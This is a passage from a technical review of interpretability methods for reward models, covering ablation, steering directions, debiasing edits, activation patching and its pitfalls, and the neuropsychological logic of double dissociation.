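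Agreement with the user was even harder to remove. The direction separated responses that agreed with the user's suggested answer from responses that didn't. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, removing it from the AllenAI model reduced how often the model followed a wrong suggestion, from 50% to 36%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion led the model to the right answer, from 83% to 37%. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, the same edit increased how often the model followed wrong suggestions, from 76% to 89%. Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is too entangled with useful signals for a linear edit to remove.

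### Why removal just before the head adds so little

All these edits act on the last hidden state, just before the reward head. If the head is a single linear layer, r = w·h + b, then with α = 1

$$w\cdot\big(h-(p\cdot h)\,p\big)=\big(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

so removing p from every state is the same as removing it from the head vector w. The score changes by −(w·p)(p·h), which is minus the direction's contribution in the attribution sum. Anyone who knows w, p and h can calculate the result without running the ablation.

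The edit is still an intervention and changes the score, but it can't reveal compensation because no computation is left that could compensate. If the toy model's researcher removed length after the maximum, the score would drop by 1 point and the researcher would not discover h3. The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't matter here, because replacing the component along p with its average instead of zero adds the same constant to every score, which cancels in reward differences.

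Since p is the average difference between two groups of responses, removing it sets the average difference between their scores to exactly zero, whatever p represents. This result is guaranteed for the responses used to calculate p, so a test of the removal needs new responses.

Removing a direction can make a model penalise a property that previously had no effect on its scores. Suppose the toy model's final state consists of the three properties C, L and A, with weights (2, 1, 0), so agreement has zero weight. In the dataset from the discussion of probes, agreeing responses are more often correct, and the average difference between agreeing and disagreeing responses is (0.6, 0, 1). Removing this "agreement" direction changes the weights to about (1.47, 1, −0.88). The model now penalises agreement by 0.88 points and gives correctness about a quarter less weight. Yet the average scores of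 agreeing and disagreeing responses in that dataset are now equal, so the edit would look completely successful.

The equation also helps explain the trouble with sycophancy. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, but an edit to a linear head subtracts the same number of points per unit of p from every response. The edit can penalize agreement with wrong users only by also penalizing agreement with right ones, unless the final state already represents the two kinds of agreement separately. Fein and colleagues tested for this separation by training a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

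### Adding a direction

In the counterpart of a stimulation experiment, Nadaf calculated directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of responses, added different multiples α of each direction v to a response's hidden state, and recorded how the score changed. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the change was almost exactly proportional to α. The table compares each direction's slope, the change in score per unit of α, with the cosine of the angle between the direction and the head vector w, which measures how closely the two point the same way.

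| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column suggests that the lines are straight simply because the head is linear, though Nadaf takes them as a strong signal that the model represents these concepts as directions. Adding αv just before a linear head changes the score by α(w·v). Since v has a length of 1, this is α times the length of w times the cosine between w and v. Every slope should then be the same multiple of its cosine, and nearly all of them are. The normalisation step, which still comes between the edit and the head, could account for the small differences.

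Nadaf's library adds directions at the final layer by default, and he names no other layer for these results. If he had added them at layer 10, for example, 22 more layers would have transformed them, and we would not expect the slopes to follow the cosines so closely. At the final layer, even a random direction would give a nearly straight line. The slopes are therefore the cosines in different units, and they provide no independent causal evidence that the model rewards agreement or anything else on the list.

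In ArmoRM the ratio ranges from 0.05 to 0.10. This is unsurprising, because Nadaf computed the cosines with an averaged head vector that doesn't produce ArmoRM's actual score.

Each direction may also capture more than its named concept. Confidence and hedging are roughly opposites, but adding either direction raises Skywork's score, and all six cosines are similar. Perhaps the positive examples of every concept share something else that raises the score. Adding the verbosity direction also raises the score, but when Nadaf tested the model on rewritten texts, it scored the shorter of two versions with the same content higher. He used only three such pairs, so this result is uncertain. The two results are compatible, though, because making a text longer also moves the hidden state in many directions other than v.

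### Choosing what to remove

Three other papers from 2026 present methods that remove suspected biases without retraining the reward model. The methods differ in where they intervene and how they select what to remove.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the head vector. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switches off features of a sparse autoencoder. CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), holds individual neurons at a fixed value.

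| | HARVE | SteerRM | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Head vector | First ten layers | Mostly early layers |
| What it removes | Up to four directions | Ten features | Up to 1,900 or 21,500 neurons, depending on the model |
| How the researchers choose | Average difference between flawed and good responses that the model ranked wrongly | Stronger and steadier activation on Markdown than on plain text | Correlation with five properties of style |
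| What replaces it | Nothing, or the reverse | Zero | The neuron's median |

Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one, with flaws such as fake authority or missing caveats. In the professional pairs, which cover law and compliance, the two responses are almost the same length. For each of eight reward models, they picked the three or four professional categories with the worst results and calculated a direction for each category. They then multiplied w's component along these directions by a strength α and subtracted the result from w. After this change, the models preferred the good response over 20 percentage points more often on average in the chosen categories. Three of the eight models got slightly worse in the remaining categories.

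They chose α separately for each model, with values from 1.1 to 2.5. A value of 1 removes a direction, and higher values reverse its effect on the reward. At 2.5, the head penalises the direction one and a half times as strongly as it used to reward it. The improvement is therefore compatible with two biases that partly cancel, with the original model rewarding something too much and the edited model rewarding it too little.

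Liu and colleagues also report that their directions have an average cosine of 0.24 with w when computed from only the training pairs that the model ranked wrongly, and −0.05 when computed from all of them. They take this as a sign that the wrongly ranked pairs better isolate what the model rewards, but selecting those pairs would produce a positive cosine even if the flaws had nothing in common. A pair is ranked wrongly exactly when the flawed response scores higher, so the flawed response's state minus the other's has a positive dot product with w, and so does the average of these differences.

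Another of their findings looks like compensation. They split each direction into a part related to style and a remainder. Removing the style part changed the models' success in the chosen categories by −0.8 points on average and removing the remainder changed it by +5.3, but removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the two parts interact. With a linear head, though, the parts' effects on the score add up exactly, so they can't interact in this way. The changes in success rate need not add up, because success depends only on which response scores higher. If a flawed response's score is higher by 1, with 0.4 coming from style and 0.6 from the rest, removing either part leaves it ahead, and only removing both takes away its lead.

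SteerRM acts much earlier in the network, so its edit can affect what the later layers compute. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, and then strip the formatting from a copy of each. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version, and most of their top 100 candidates were in layers 1 to 3. They then set the top ten to zero in six Llama reward models and tested the models on RM-Bench. The incorrect response has the better formatting in RM-Bench's Hard pairs, and the correct response does in its Easy pairs.

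Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on the Easy ones, as expected if formatting counts for less. A gain on Hard pairs alone would be less convincing, because a general improvement could also produce it. But the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy only shrank from about 42 points to 29. The remaining gap could come from formatting information outside the ten features, compensation in later layers, or style differences other than Markdown. On pairs with equal formatting, all six models lost a little accuracy, 1 point on average.

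Besides switching off ten features, the edit replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. In their main results, Sun and colleagues compare this edited model with the untouched one. They measured the effect of reconstruction alone when they chose their layers, and in the first ten layers it typically moved the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points. The right comparison for the ten features is therefore a model that runs on reconstructed states with no features switched off.

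Sun and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is necessary, because a simpler method did far worse. That method calculated the average difference between formatted and plain responses at each layer and subtracted it from every hidden state. In one Skywork model, accuracy rose from 47% to 82% on the Hard pairs but fell from 89% to 21% on the Easy pairs. They attribute this to formatting being entangled with content. But the edit seems to have overshot, since the model now preferred the plainer response about 80% of the time in both sets. The hidden state accumulates from layer to layer, so subtracting the full difference at several layers can remove it several times over. The method also subtracts the same amount from plain responses, which have no formatting to remove. A projection like that of Fein and colleagues, applied at one early layer, would have been a fairer comparison.

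CIRM uses correlation to choose which neurons to change. Shinoda and colleagues ran two reward models on 500 examples and picked the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with a response's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the prompt. They then fixed each neuron's activation at its median. They also tried setting activations to zero or copying them from the other response in the pair, but medians gave the best results on reward-model benchmarks.

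To test whether this reduced the biases, they had each model choose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. The smaller model, GRM, chose the longer response as the best in 54.9% of cases before the edit and 51.7% after it. For the larger model, FsfairX, the rate rose from 63.2% to 63.4%. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that they edited too few neurons in FsfairX, 1,900 out of 2.2 million. The neurons may also have carried information about length that the model never used for scoring, as h4 does with agreement, or other neurons may have taken over, as h3 does for h2. Removing more neurons would not clearly distinguish these explanations, because a larger group is more likely to contain both the neurons that matter and their backups. A better test would be to lengthen some responses, keep everything else as similar as possible, and measure the effect at each layer with and without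 the edit. If the neurons had backups, the edit would reduce the effect of length in the layers just after them, but the effect would increase again in later layers.

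## What does patching activations between two responses show?

A researcher who ablates an activation has to choose what replaces it. Patching takes the replacement from a run on another response, and a preference pair already contains one.

### Noising and denoising

The researcher runs the reward model on both responses and saves the activations. They then rerun it on one response, overwrite a single activation with the saved value from the other, let the later layers compute as usual, and record how much the score changes. For a model with 32 layers, testing every sublayer takes 64 such runs.

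Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of copying, noising and denoising. On a preference pair, noising copies an activation from the dispreferred response into the preferred one, to test whether the preference depends on the activation it replaces. If it does, the preferred response's score should drop. Denoising copies an activation from the preferred response into the dispreferred one, to test whether that activation is enough on its own to raise the dispreferred response's score.

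The table shows the result of patching each unit of the toy model separately between the preferred response (score 3) and the dispreferred one (score 0).

| Unit | Registers | Points lost by noising | Points gained by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Correctness | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | Length | 0.1 | 1 |
| h3 | Length (backup) | 0 | 0.9 |
| h4 | Agreement | 0 | 0 |

Noising and denoising give the same effect sizes for correctness and agreement, but noising h2 lowers the reward by 0.1 points while denoising it raises the reward by a full point. Noising h2 has the same effect as ablating it, because the rest of the run still comes from a long response and the backup takes over. In the denoising run, the rest comes from a short response, so the backup is inactive and h2 alone raises the maximum from 0 to 1. The noising losses add up to 2.1 and the denoising gains to 3.9, although the reward difference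 is 3.

The asymmetry reverses when two parts have to work together. For example, a reward model might give a point for citing a source only if the answer is correct. Noising either the correctness unit or the citation unit loses that point, while denoising just one of them gains nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recommends denoising when any one of several parts is enough, and noising when all of them are necessary. Researchers seldom know beforehand which case applies, so running both is safest.

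In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that the effect of a patch is the sum of the component's own effect and an interaction term, which depends on the state of the other components. For h2, the effect is 1 when h3 is off and 0.1 when h3 is on, so the interaction is −0.9. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2, they found that such interactions cause patching to miss some components and exaggerate the importance of others. Ranking components by their individual patching effects can therefore miss a mechanism that shows up only when a researcher patches several at once.

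### A patch tests the contrast between two texts

If both responses are long, h2 and h3 have the same values in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. A researcher who used only such pairs would conclude that these units don't matter, although length is one of the toy model's criteria. As *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) puts it, the second prompt "essentially defines the task".

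The two responses in most preference pairs differ in many ways at once. The preferred response may be more accurate, longer, better formatted and more polite. If patching layer 12 lowers its score by 4 points, the layer could be carrying information about any or all of these properties.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using pairs of inputs that differ in a controlled way and running several further checks. Ablating the component should destroy the behaviour that patching restores, the effect should carry over to new prompts, and patching unrelated activations should do little. To test a claim about correctness, a researcher might use two copies of a solution, with one wrong number in the second. The effect of a patch would then concern only that error, so the researcher would need to test many kinds of error before drawing conclusions about correctness in general.

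### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf compared patching with attribution along the head vector in Skywork's model and ArmoRM. He took the first pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, noised each of the 64 sublayers in turn, and ranked the sublayers by the size of the effect. He then ranked them by the size of their contributions and correlated the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed.

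| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On these pairs, the sublayers with large contributions were not the ones with large patching effects. In Skywork, the relation between the two was, if anything, negative. The table below lists the top three sublayers by each method for the Skywork helpfulness pair.

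| Rank | By attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP of layer 32: 5.60 | MLP of layer 1: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP of layer 31: 1.90 | MLP of layer 2: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP of layer 30: 0.91 | Attention of layer 1: 6.09 |

The late MLPs with the largest attributions had patching effects close to zero. On the correctness pair, attention in layers 12, 10 and 15 had the largest patching effects, between 13 and 16 points.

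One pair of each kind is a very small sample, and Nadaf says the individual figures should be read as point estimates. Patching all 64 sublayers took about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution. The results may also depend on a few extreme sublayers. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation, which takes the sizes of the effects into account, was 0.42, while the rank correlation was 0.125.

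Nadaf explains the disagreement by redundancy. On this account, the network can do without a late MLP because parallel paths compensate, but nothing later can make up for the loss of an early layer. He concludes that attribution is useful for exploration but can't replace patching for supporting causal claims.

### Does redundancy explain the result?

That conclusion is sound, but redundancy can't explain the most striking figure. Only the normalisation step and the reward head come after the last MLP, so no later component can compensate for patching it. The earlier sublayers have already written their outputs into the final state, so they can't compensate either.

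In fact, the effect of patching the last MLP follows from simple algebra. Let m⁺ and m⁻ be its outputs at the final token of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Noising replaces m⁺ with m⁻ in the sum that makes up the final state, so, leaving normalisation aside, the score falls by

$$w\cdot m^+ - w\cdot m^-$$

This is exactly the MLP's contribution to the reward difference. A sublayer that contributes 5.60 should therefore have a noising effect of about 5.60.

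Normalisation could change this figure but is unlikely to cancel it. If the preferred response scored 10, losing 5.60 would leave 4.40, and the root mean square of the final state would have to shrink by more than half to bring the score back to 10. Nadaf's contributions also leave out the final normalisation, so they may not be in quite the same units as the score, which could make the expected effect smaller but not zero.

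The appendix to Nadaf's paper suggests a simpler explanation. The two responses usually have different lengths, and his library copies activations position by position from the start, up to the length of the shorter response. Suppose the preferred response has 500 tokens and the dispreferred one has 300. Noising then replaces the activations at positions 1 to 300 but does not patch positions 301 to 500. The reward head reads only position 500. No information moves between positions after the last attention sublayer, so patching the last MLP at the first 300 positions has no effect on the score.

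If the preferred response is the shorter one, say 300 tokens against 500, the patch does reach its final token, but the activations come from position 300 of the longer response. That position is probably in the middle of a sentence, where the network doesn't need to have computed a score. The noising effect would then measure the difference between the end of one response and the middle of another.

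The two methods also cover different token positions. Nadaf computes contributions from the final token alone, but his patches replace a sublayer's output at every shared position. An early MLP that processes each word at its own position will therefore have a small contribution at the final token and a large patching effect, even if no part of the network is redundant.

This probably accounts for the 30.31. The first MLP comes after only one round of attention, so its output at each position should depend heavily on the word there. Replacing that output along the whole response is close to swapping the text, except that the original embeddings remain and later layers receive a mixture of two unrelated answers. A large effect therefore doesn't show that the first MLP assesses helpfulness. The size of the effect also suggests a garbled input. Skywork's helpfulness pairs differ in reward by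 6.4 on average, and a patch that only made the preferred response look like the dispreferred one probably wouldn't change the score by nearly five times that.

This analysis relies on the published description of the library, and Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the pairs. Redundancy may well be common in the middle of the network, but this experiment can't distinguish it from misaligned patches.

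A better test would use pairs of responses that have the same number of tokens and differ in only a few words, so that each position in one response corresponds to the same position in the other. It would patch the final token separately from the earlier ones, since attribution covers only the final token. The researcher would first run two checks with known results. Copying the whole final state should transfer the entire reward difference, and patching the last MLP at the final token should reproduce its contribution, apart from normalisation. If both checks succeeded, the researcher could patch earlier layers. Any difference there between contributions and patching effects would show how later layers respond to the patch, including by compensating for it. The researcher would need to repeat this on perhaps a hundred pairs, patching in both directions.

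### Estimating a patch with a gradient

Running the model once for every component becomes expensive when there are thousands of neurons or features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. (Despite its name, it doesn't divide the score into parts.) If a is the activation in the current run and a′ the value from the other response, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a R \cdot (a' - a)$$

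or the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, multiplied by how far the patch would move it. This is the same approximation that some researchers use to give credit to tokens, applied inside the network.

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes. When the toy model scores the preferred response, h2 sets the maximum, so the gradient with respect to h2 is 1 and the estimated loss from noising it is 1 point. The true loss is 0.1 points, because the backup sets the maximum once h2 drops below 0.9.

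In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with real patches in language models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. For each task, they averaged the error of the estimates over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. This average error was between 7% and 69%. In Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Skywork's reward model, it was about 20% when the model had to pick the right name or a larger number, and 53% when it had to recall facts.

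Errors of this size can make an important component look unimportant. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but only 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, which is also what goes wrong in the toy model. The curvature of the patched component's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature that mattered, and using it as a correction produced errors of more than 750%. They therefore add a term that measures curvature through the whole network:

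$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a R\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a'-a$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. They can also split the move from a to a′ into several smaller steps and correct each one. In Llama's name task, one correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and five steps reduced it to 3.5%. For factual recall, five steps only brought it from 53% to 49%. In one small model, a single correction more than doubled the error, because the patch moved the activation too far for the formula to hold.

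In the toy model, a single correction would not help, because the maximum is flat and has a second derivative of zero on either side of the point where h3 takes over. Five steps would estimate a loss of 0.2, which is much closer to 0.1. Zhang and Wang's theory assumes smooth functions, and a maximum is not smooth, but the example shows why smaller steps are more likely to detect a backup.

Their experiments replaced single tokens or names. Two responses in a preference pair usually differ in nearly every word, so δ will often be larger, and the leading error term grows with δ². The estimate can still produce a shortlist of components, but a researcher should confirm each one with a real patch.

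### Patching a single direction

Patching a whole sublayer also copies everything else that it carries. To test one property, a researcher can copy only the part of the activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \big(v\cdot a' - v\cdot a\big)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search, a common way to choose v, uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patching best produces the intended change in output. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching such a direction can produce the intended change for the wrong reason.

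Their argument is easy to reproduce in the toy model with a fifth unit, h5, that is 0 on every response. Adding 2·h5 to the score formula therefore doesn't change any of the scores. The preferred response has h4 = 1 and h5 = 0, and the dispreferred one has 0 for both. Patching from the preferred response into the dispreferred one along v = (h4 + h5)/√2, the direction halfway between h4 and h5, sets both units to 0.5 in the dispreferred response and raises its score by 1.

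The direction v combines two units, h4 and h5. h4 differs between the two responses but is disconnected, because the formula multiplies it by zero. h5 can affect the score but is dormant, with a value of 0 in both responses. Patching either unit alone, or both completely, therefore leaves the score unchanged. Patching along v changes the score because it uses the difference in h4 to activate h5. The researcher might mistakenly conclude that v carries agreement with the user and that the model gives a point for it.

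Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified attention heads that detect which name came first, and later heads that use this information. An MLP between them seemed to play little part in the task. Makelov and colleagues searched for two directions that, when patched, would make the model predict the wrong name. One was in this MLP and the other was in the running state that passes between the layers. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

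| What they patched | Middle MLP | Running state |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, and removing the part of the direction that the next step of the computation ignores eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the running state had neither problem. Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching for directions in the running state, which all information has to pass through, and checking how a patch produces its effect.

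Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) They think these directions reflect how the network represents information, and argue that the test for a disconnected part can also reject a correct direction. Their example is a network whose three hidden units have values (x, 0, x) for input x and output weights (0, 2, 1), so the third unit carries x to the output. Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this changes the output only to 1.8.

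The example works only because the remaining direction is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to the length that the patching formula requires makes the output 5, so the correct direction passes the test, but the illusory direction in the same example passes too. With a single output number, whatever remains after removing the disconnected part always points along the output weights, and patching along those always transfers the whole difference. The same would happen at a reward head. Researchers using this test on a reward model should apply it to a component with many outputs, such as an MLP.

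Two of Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The first is that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the running state, which they would interpret as a failure to find anything. A patch can reduce the model's preference substantially without changing its answer. The second objection concerns another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction fitted to one pair may just force the desired answer on that pair, so researchers should fit it on many examples and test it on others.

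The two sides also disagree about what the patch does inside the MLP. Makelov and colleagues measured the part of the MLP's output that the later heads respond to, and found that it depended only weakly on the order of the names until they patched the direction. Wu and colleagues consider such evidence weak because activation patterns alone can't support strong causal claims about a model. Whatever the effect is called, which side is right matters to someone who wants to know a reward model's criteria. In the extended toy model, v has a causal effect on the score, but none of the responses the model was built to score earns a point through h5.

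### Activations that no text produces

The same worry applies to patching in general, because it combines activations from two different texts. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying individual coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce a point outside the natural set, for almost any shape of that set. If the natural points fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge, taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. They also tested three common methods on real models, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, and found that all three shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

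Some of these shifts are harmless. If no later computation depends on the direction in which an activation has moved, the shift doesn't change the score. Other shifts give misleading results, which Grant and colleagues illustrate with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to each of two B inputs makes the network classify both as A, as intended. But only one of them produces that output through a unit that natural A inputs activate. The other activates a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. Someone who looked only at the output would count both as confirmation that the direction explains how the network recognises A.

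A shift may not matter to a developer who only wants an edit that works, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally scores text. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by adding a penalty to the search for directions. The penalty keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same properties. They caution that smaller shifts can still activate hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

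Nadaf's library includes a check based on their paper. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of normal activations, relative to how much those usually vary in each direction, and flags any distance above 2. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if the patch also changes the score by at least a tenth of the reward difference.

As described, this check has two problems. First, a distance of 2 is unusual for a single number, but distance grows with the number of dimensions. For activations with 4,096 numbers and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the typical distance is about the square root of 4,096, or 64. The check would therefore flag almost every natural activation, and would classify a patch as pernicious simply because it had a large effect. Second, an activation copied whole from another response is natural in itself, because the network produced it, but its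 combination with the rest of the run may be unnatural. An example is the first MLP's output for one text alongside the embeddings of another. To detect this, the check would have to examine the activations of later layers after the patch.

### Patching between two models

Researchers can avoid mismatched texts by giving the same text to two versions of a model and copying activations between them. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) did this with Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on 80 preference pairs. He copied hidden states from the tuned model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much this increased the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. The increase was concentrated in the middle layers, and he concludes that preference training acts through a small part of the network.

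Both models are policies, which write responses, so the experiment is evidence about where tuning changed what a model is likely to say. A reward model trained on similar preferences could compute its scores elsewhere.

There are also reasons to doubt the conclusion about policies. The paper states in one place that the tuned model was trained with supervised fine-tuning and in another that it was trained with DPO, a preference-training method. A regression meant to confirm the role of the middle layers gave only one layer a non-zero weight, and that weight was negative, meaning that a larger change in the layer's activations went with a smaller effect. Chaudhury also reports that patching four components of a layer's activity reproduced nearly the whole effect, but gives their share of the variance as about 15% in the text and 0.986 in a table.

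The pattern across layers is also puzzling. If each patch replaces the entire running state, as the description suggests, patching the last layer should make the original model behave almost exactly like the tuned one. A larger effect in the middle would mean that a hybrid of the two models favours preferred responses more strongly than the tuned model does. This could indicate unnatural activations, since the original model's later layers would be processing states they never received in training.

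The same design could still be useful for a reward model. A researcher could run the reward model and the language model it started from on the same response, and copy the running state after each layer from the language model into the reward model. All the tokens would match, including the final one. If copying the state after layer 10 left the scores almost unchanged but copying it after layer 20 made them useless, the changes from reward training that matter most for scoring would probably lie between those layers. Doing this with pairs of responses that differ only in length, or only in correctness, would show whether those changes lie in the same layers for both.

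## When do two interventions show that two criteria are separate?

Suppose that ablating one part of a reward model weakens its preference for correct answers, and ablating another part weakens its preference for long ones. A developer who wants to reduce the preference for length needs to know whether an edit can do so without harming the preference for correctness. These two results don't show this, because each part might affect both preferences, so the developer has to test each ablation on both. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have made this crossed comparison since the 1950s, and they have long disagreed about how much it proves.

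### Two patients with opposite memory problems

In the 1960s, most psychologists believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Davies recounts how evidence from two patients changed this view. Surgeons had removed parts of both temporal lobes from one of them, HM, who could still repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the standard view, because if long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and something more, the surgery might have removed only the extra part.

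The same view ruled out a patient like KF, who lost his short-term memory after a severe head injury but could still form long-term memories. When KF heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned pairs of words as well as healthy people do. When a colleague first told the psychologist Tim Shallice about KF, Shallice replied that such a patient was theoretically impossible. Psychologists then turned to models with a second route into long-term memory.

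Each patient alone shows a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. Together they form a double dissociation, because the ability impaired in each patient was spared in the other.

A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one task may be harder than the other. In 1930, Karl Lashley reported that rats trained on a complex maze did badly after losing more than 15% of the cortex, whichever part they lost. Rats trained on a simpler maze did as well as before even after losing up to half. A lesion of 30% would therefore impair performance on the complex maze but not the simple one, but this would not show that the brain has separate regions for the two.

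Researchers can make the same mistake with reward models. Any ablation that makes the scores noisier will probably disrupt the comparison between two proofs that differ in one step before it disrupts the comparison between a proof and a blank page, even if the ablated component has nothing to do with checking proofs.

### How one system can produce opposite dissociations

Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, thought that finding one would rule out this explanation. Shallice showed in 1988 that whether it does depends on how researchers define the term. The table gives invented results for two patients with damage to the same system.

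| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95% | 60% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 20% | 40% |

Damage to a single system could produce opposite dissociations in two patients. This could happen if performance on Task I withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily. Patient A, with mild damage, would do better on Task I than on Task II. Patient B, with severe damage, would do better on Task II than on Task I, but worse than patient A on both.

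Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients within each task. Patient A must do better than patient B on Task I and worse on Task II. Different amounts of damage to one system can't produce this pattern, as long as more damage never improves performance on either task.

### What a double dissociation leaves open

Even Shallice's stricter pattern doesn't prove that two tasks rely on separate parts. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use the same two parts. If Task I depends more heavily on the first part and Task II on the second, partial damage to each part produces a double dissociation.

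Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage can produce opposite deficits in a network without separate modules (cited in Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*). Their network read each word by way of its meaning. Damage to the direct connections impaired the reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to a circuit that refined rough estimates of meaning impaired the reading of concrete words more. Both sets of connections processed every word, but concrete words relied more on the refining circuit because their meanings had more features for it to use. Plaut studied the same network again in 1995 and argued that its specialisation did not correspond in any simple way to its structure.

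Shallice himself gave an example in which the damaged system has no distinct parts. One patient may have a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of vision and another a blind spot at 9 degrees. Each can see where the other can't, but both have damage to the same continuous map of the visual field. A reward model could represent length in a similar way, with some neurons responding to short answers and others to long ones. One ablation might then abolish the preference for 200 words over 100, and another the preference for 1,000 over 500. Counting these preferences as two criteria would be a mistake.

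A lesion can also cause a deficit without showing what the damaged part normally did. A cat that loses the visual cortex on one side of its brain stops turning towards objects on the opposite side. A second lesion, in a midbrain structure on the undamaged side, can bring the behaviour back, because the first lesion had upset a balance between parts that inhibit each other. Neuroscientists who modelled such circuits concluded that neither single nor double dissociations reliably show which part does what.

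Reward models can contain the same kind of balance. In the earlier example of a final state with head weights (1, −1), the two contributions of length cancel, so the intact model has no length criterion. Ablating the second entry, which holds only length, leaves the preference for correctness unchanged and creates a 1-point preference for length. A researcher who noticed only that the ablation affected length and not correctness might wrongly conclude that this entry serves a length criterion.

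Shallice's argument also assumes that damage never improves performance, which is reasonable for patients but not for reward models. Dunn and Kirsner, whose 2003 paper asked what double dissociations allow us to infer, had pointed out in 1988 that a single process can produce opposite effects if it helps one task and hinders the other. Suppose a reward model computes

$$r = g\,C + (3-g)\,L$$

where C and L are correctness and length, and g is an internal quantity that normally equals 1.5. Both properties are then worth 1.5 points. An edit that raises g to 2.5 makes correctness worth 2.5 points and length 0.5, and an edit that lowers g to 0.5 does the reverse. This meets Shallice's condition with only one quantity involved. The pattern gives itself away in that each edit increases the preference it was supposed to spare. "Spared" should therefore mean unchanged, not merely undamaged. Dunn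 and Kirsner also proposed looking for further conditions in which the two tasks change in the same direction. Changing g can never lower both preferences, so an edit that did would show that g was not the whole story.

Davies accepts that a double dissociation has many possible explanations, but doesn't think this makes it useless. Critics have shown that it is not the "conclusive proof" Teuber wrote of, but no other evidence in science, including reaction times, proves an explanatory theory either. On Davies's account, a double dissociation favours separate parts if they explain it better than the rival theories do, given everything else known about the system. KF's results, for example, were very hard to explain with a single memory route, though they did not prove that there are two.

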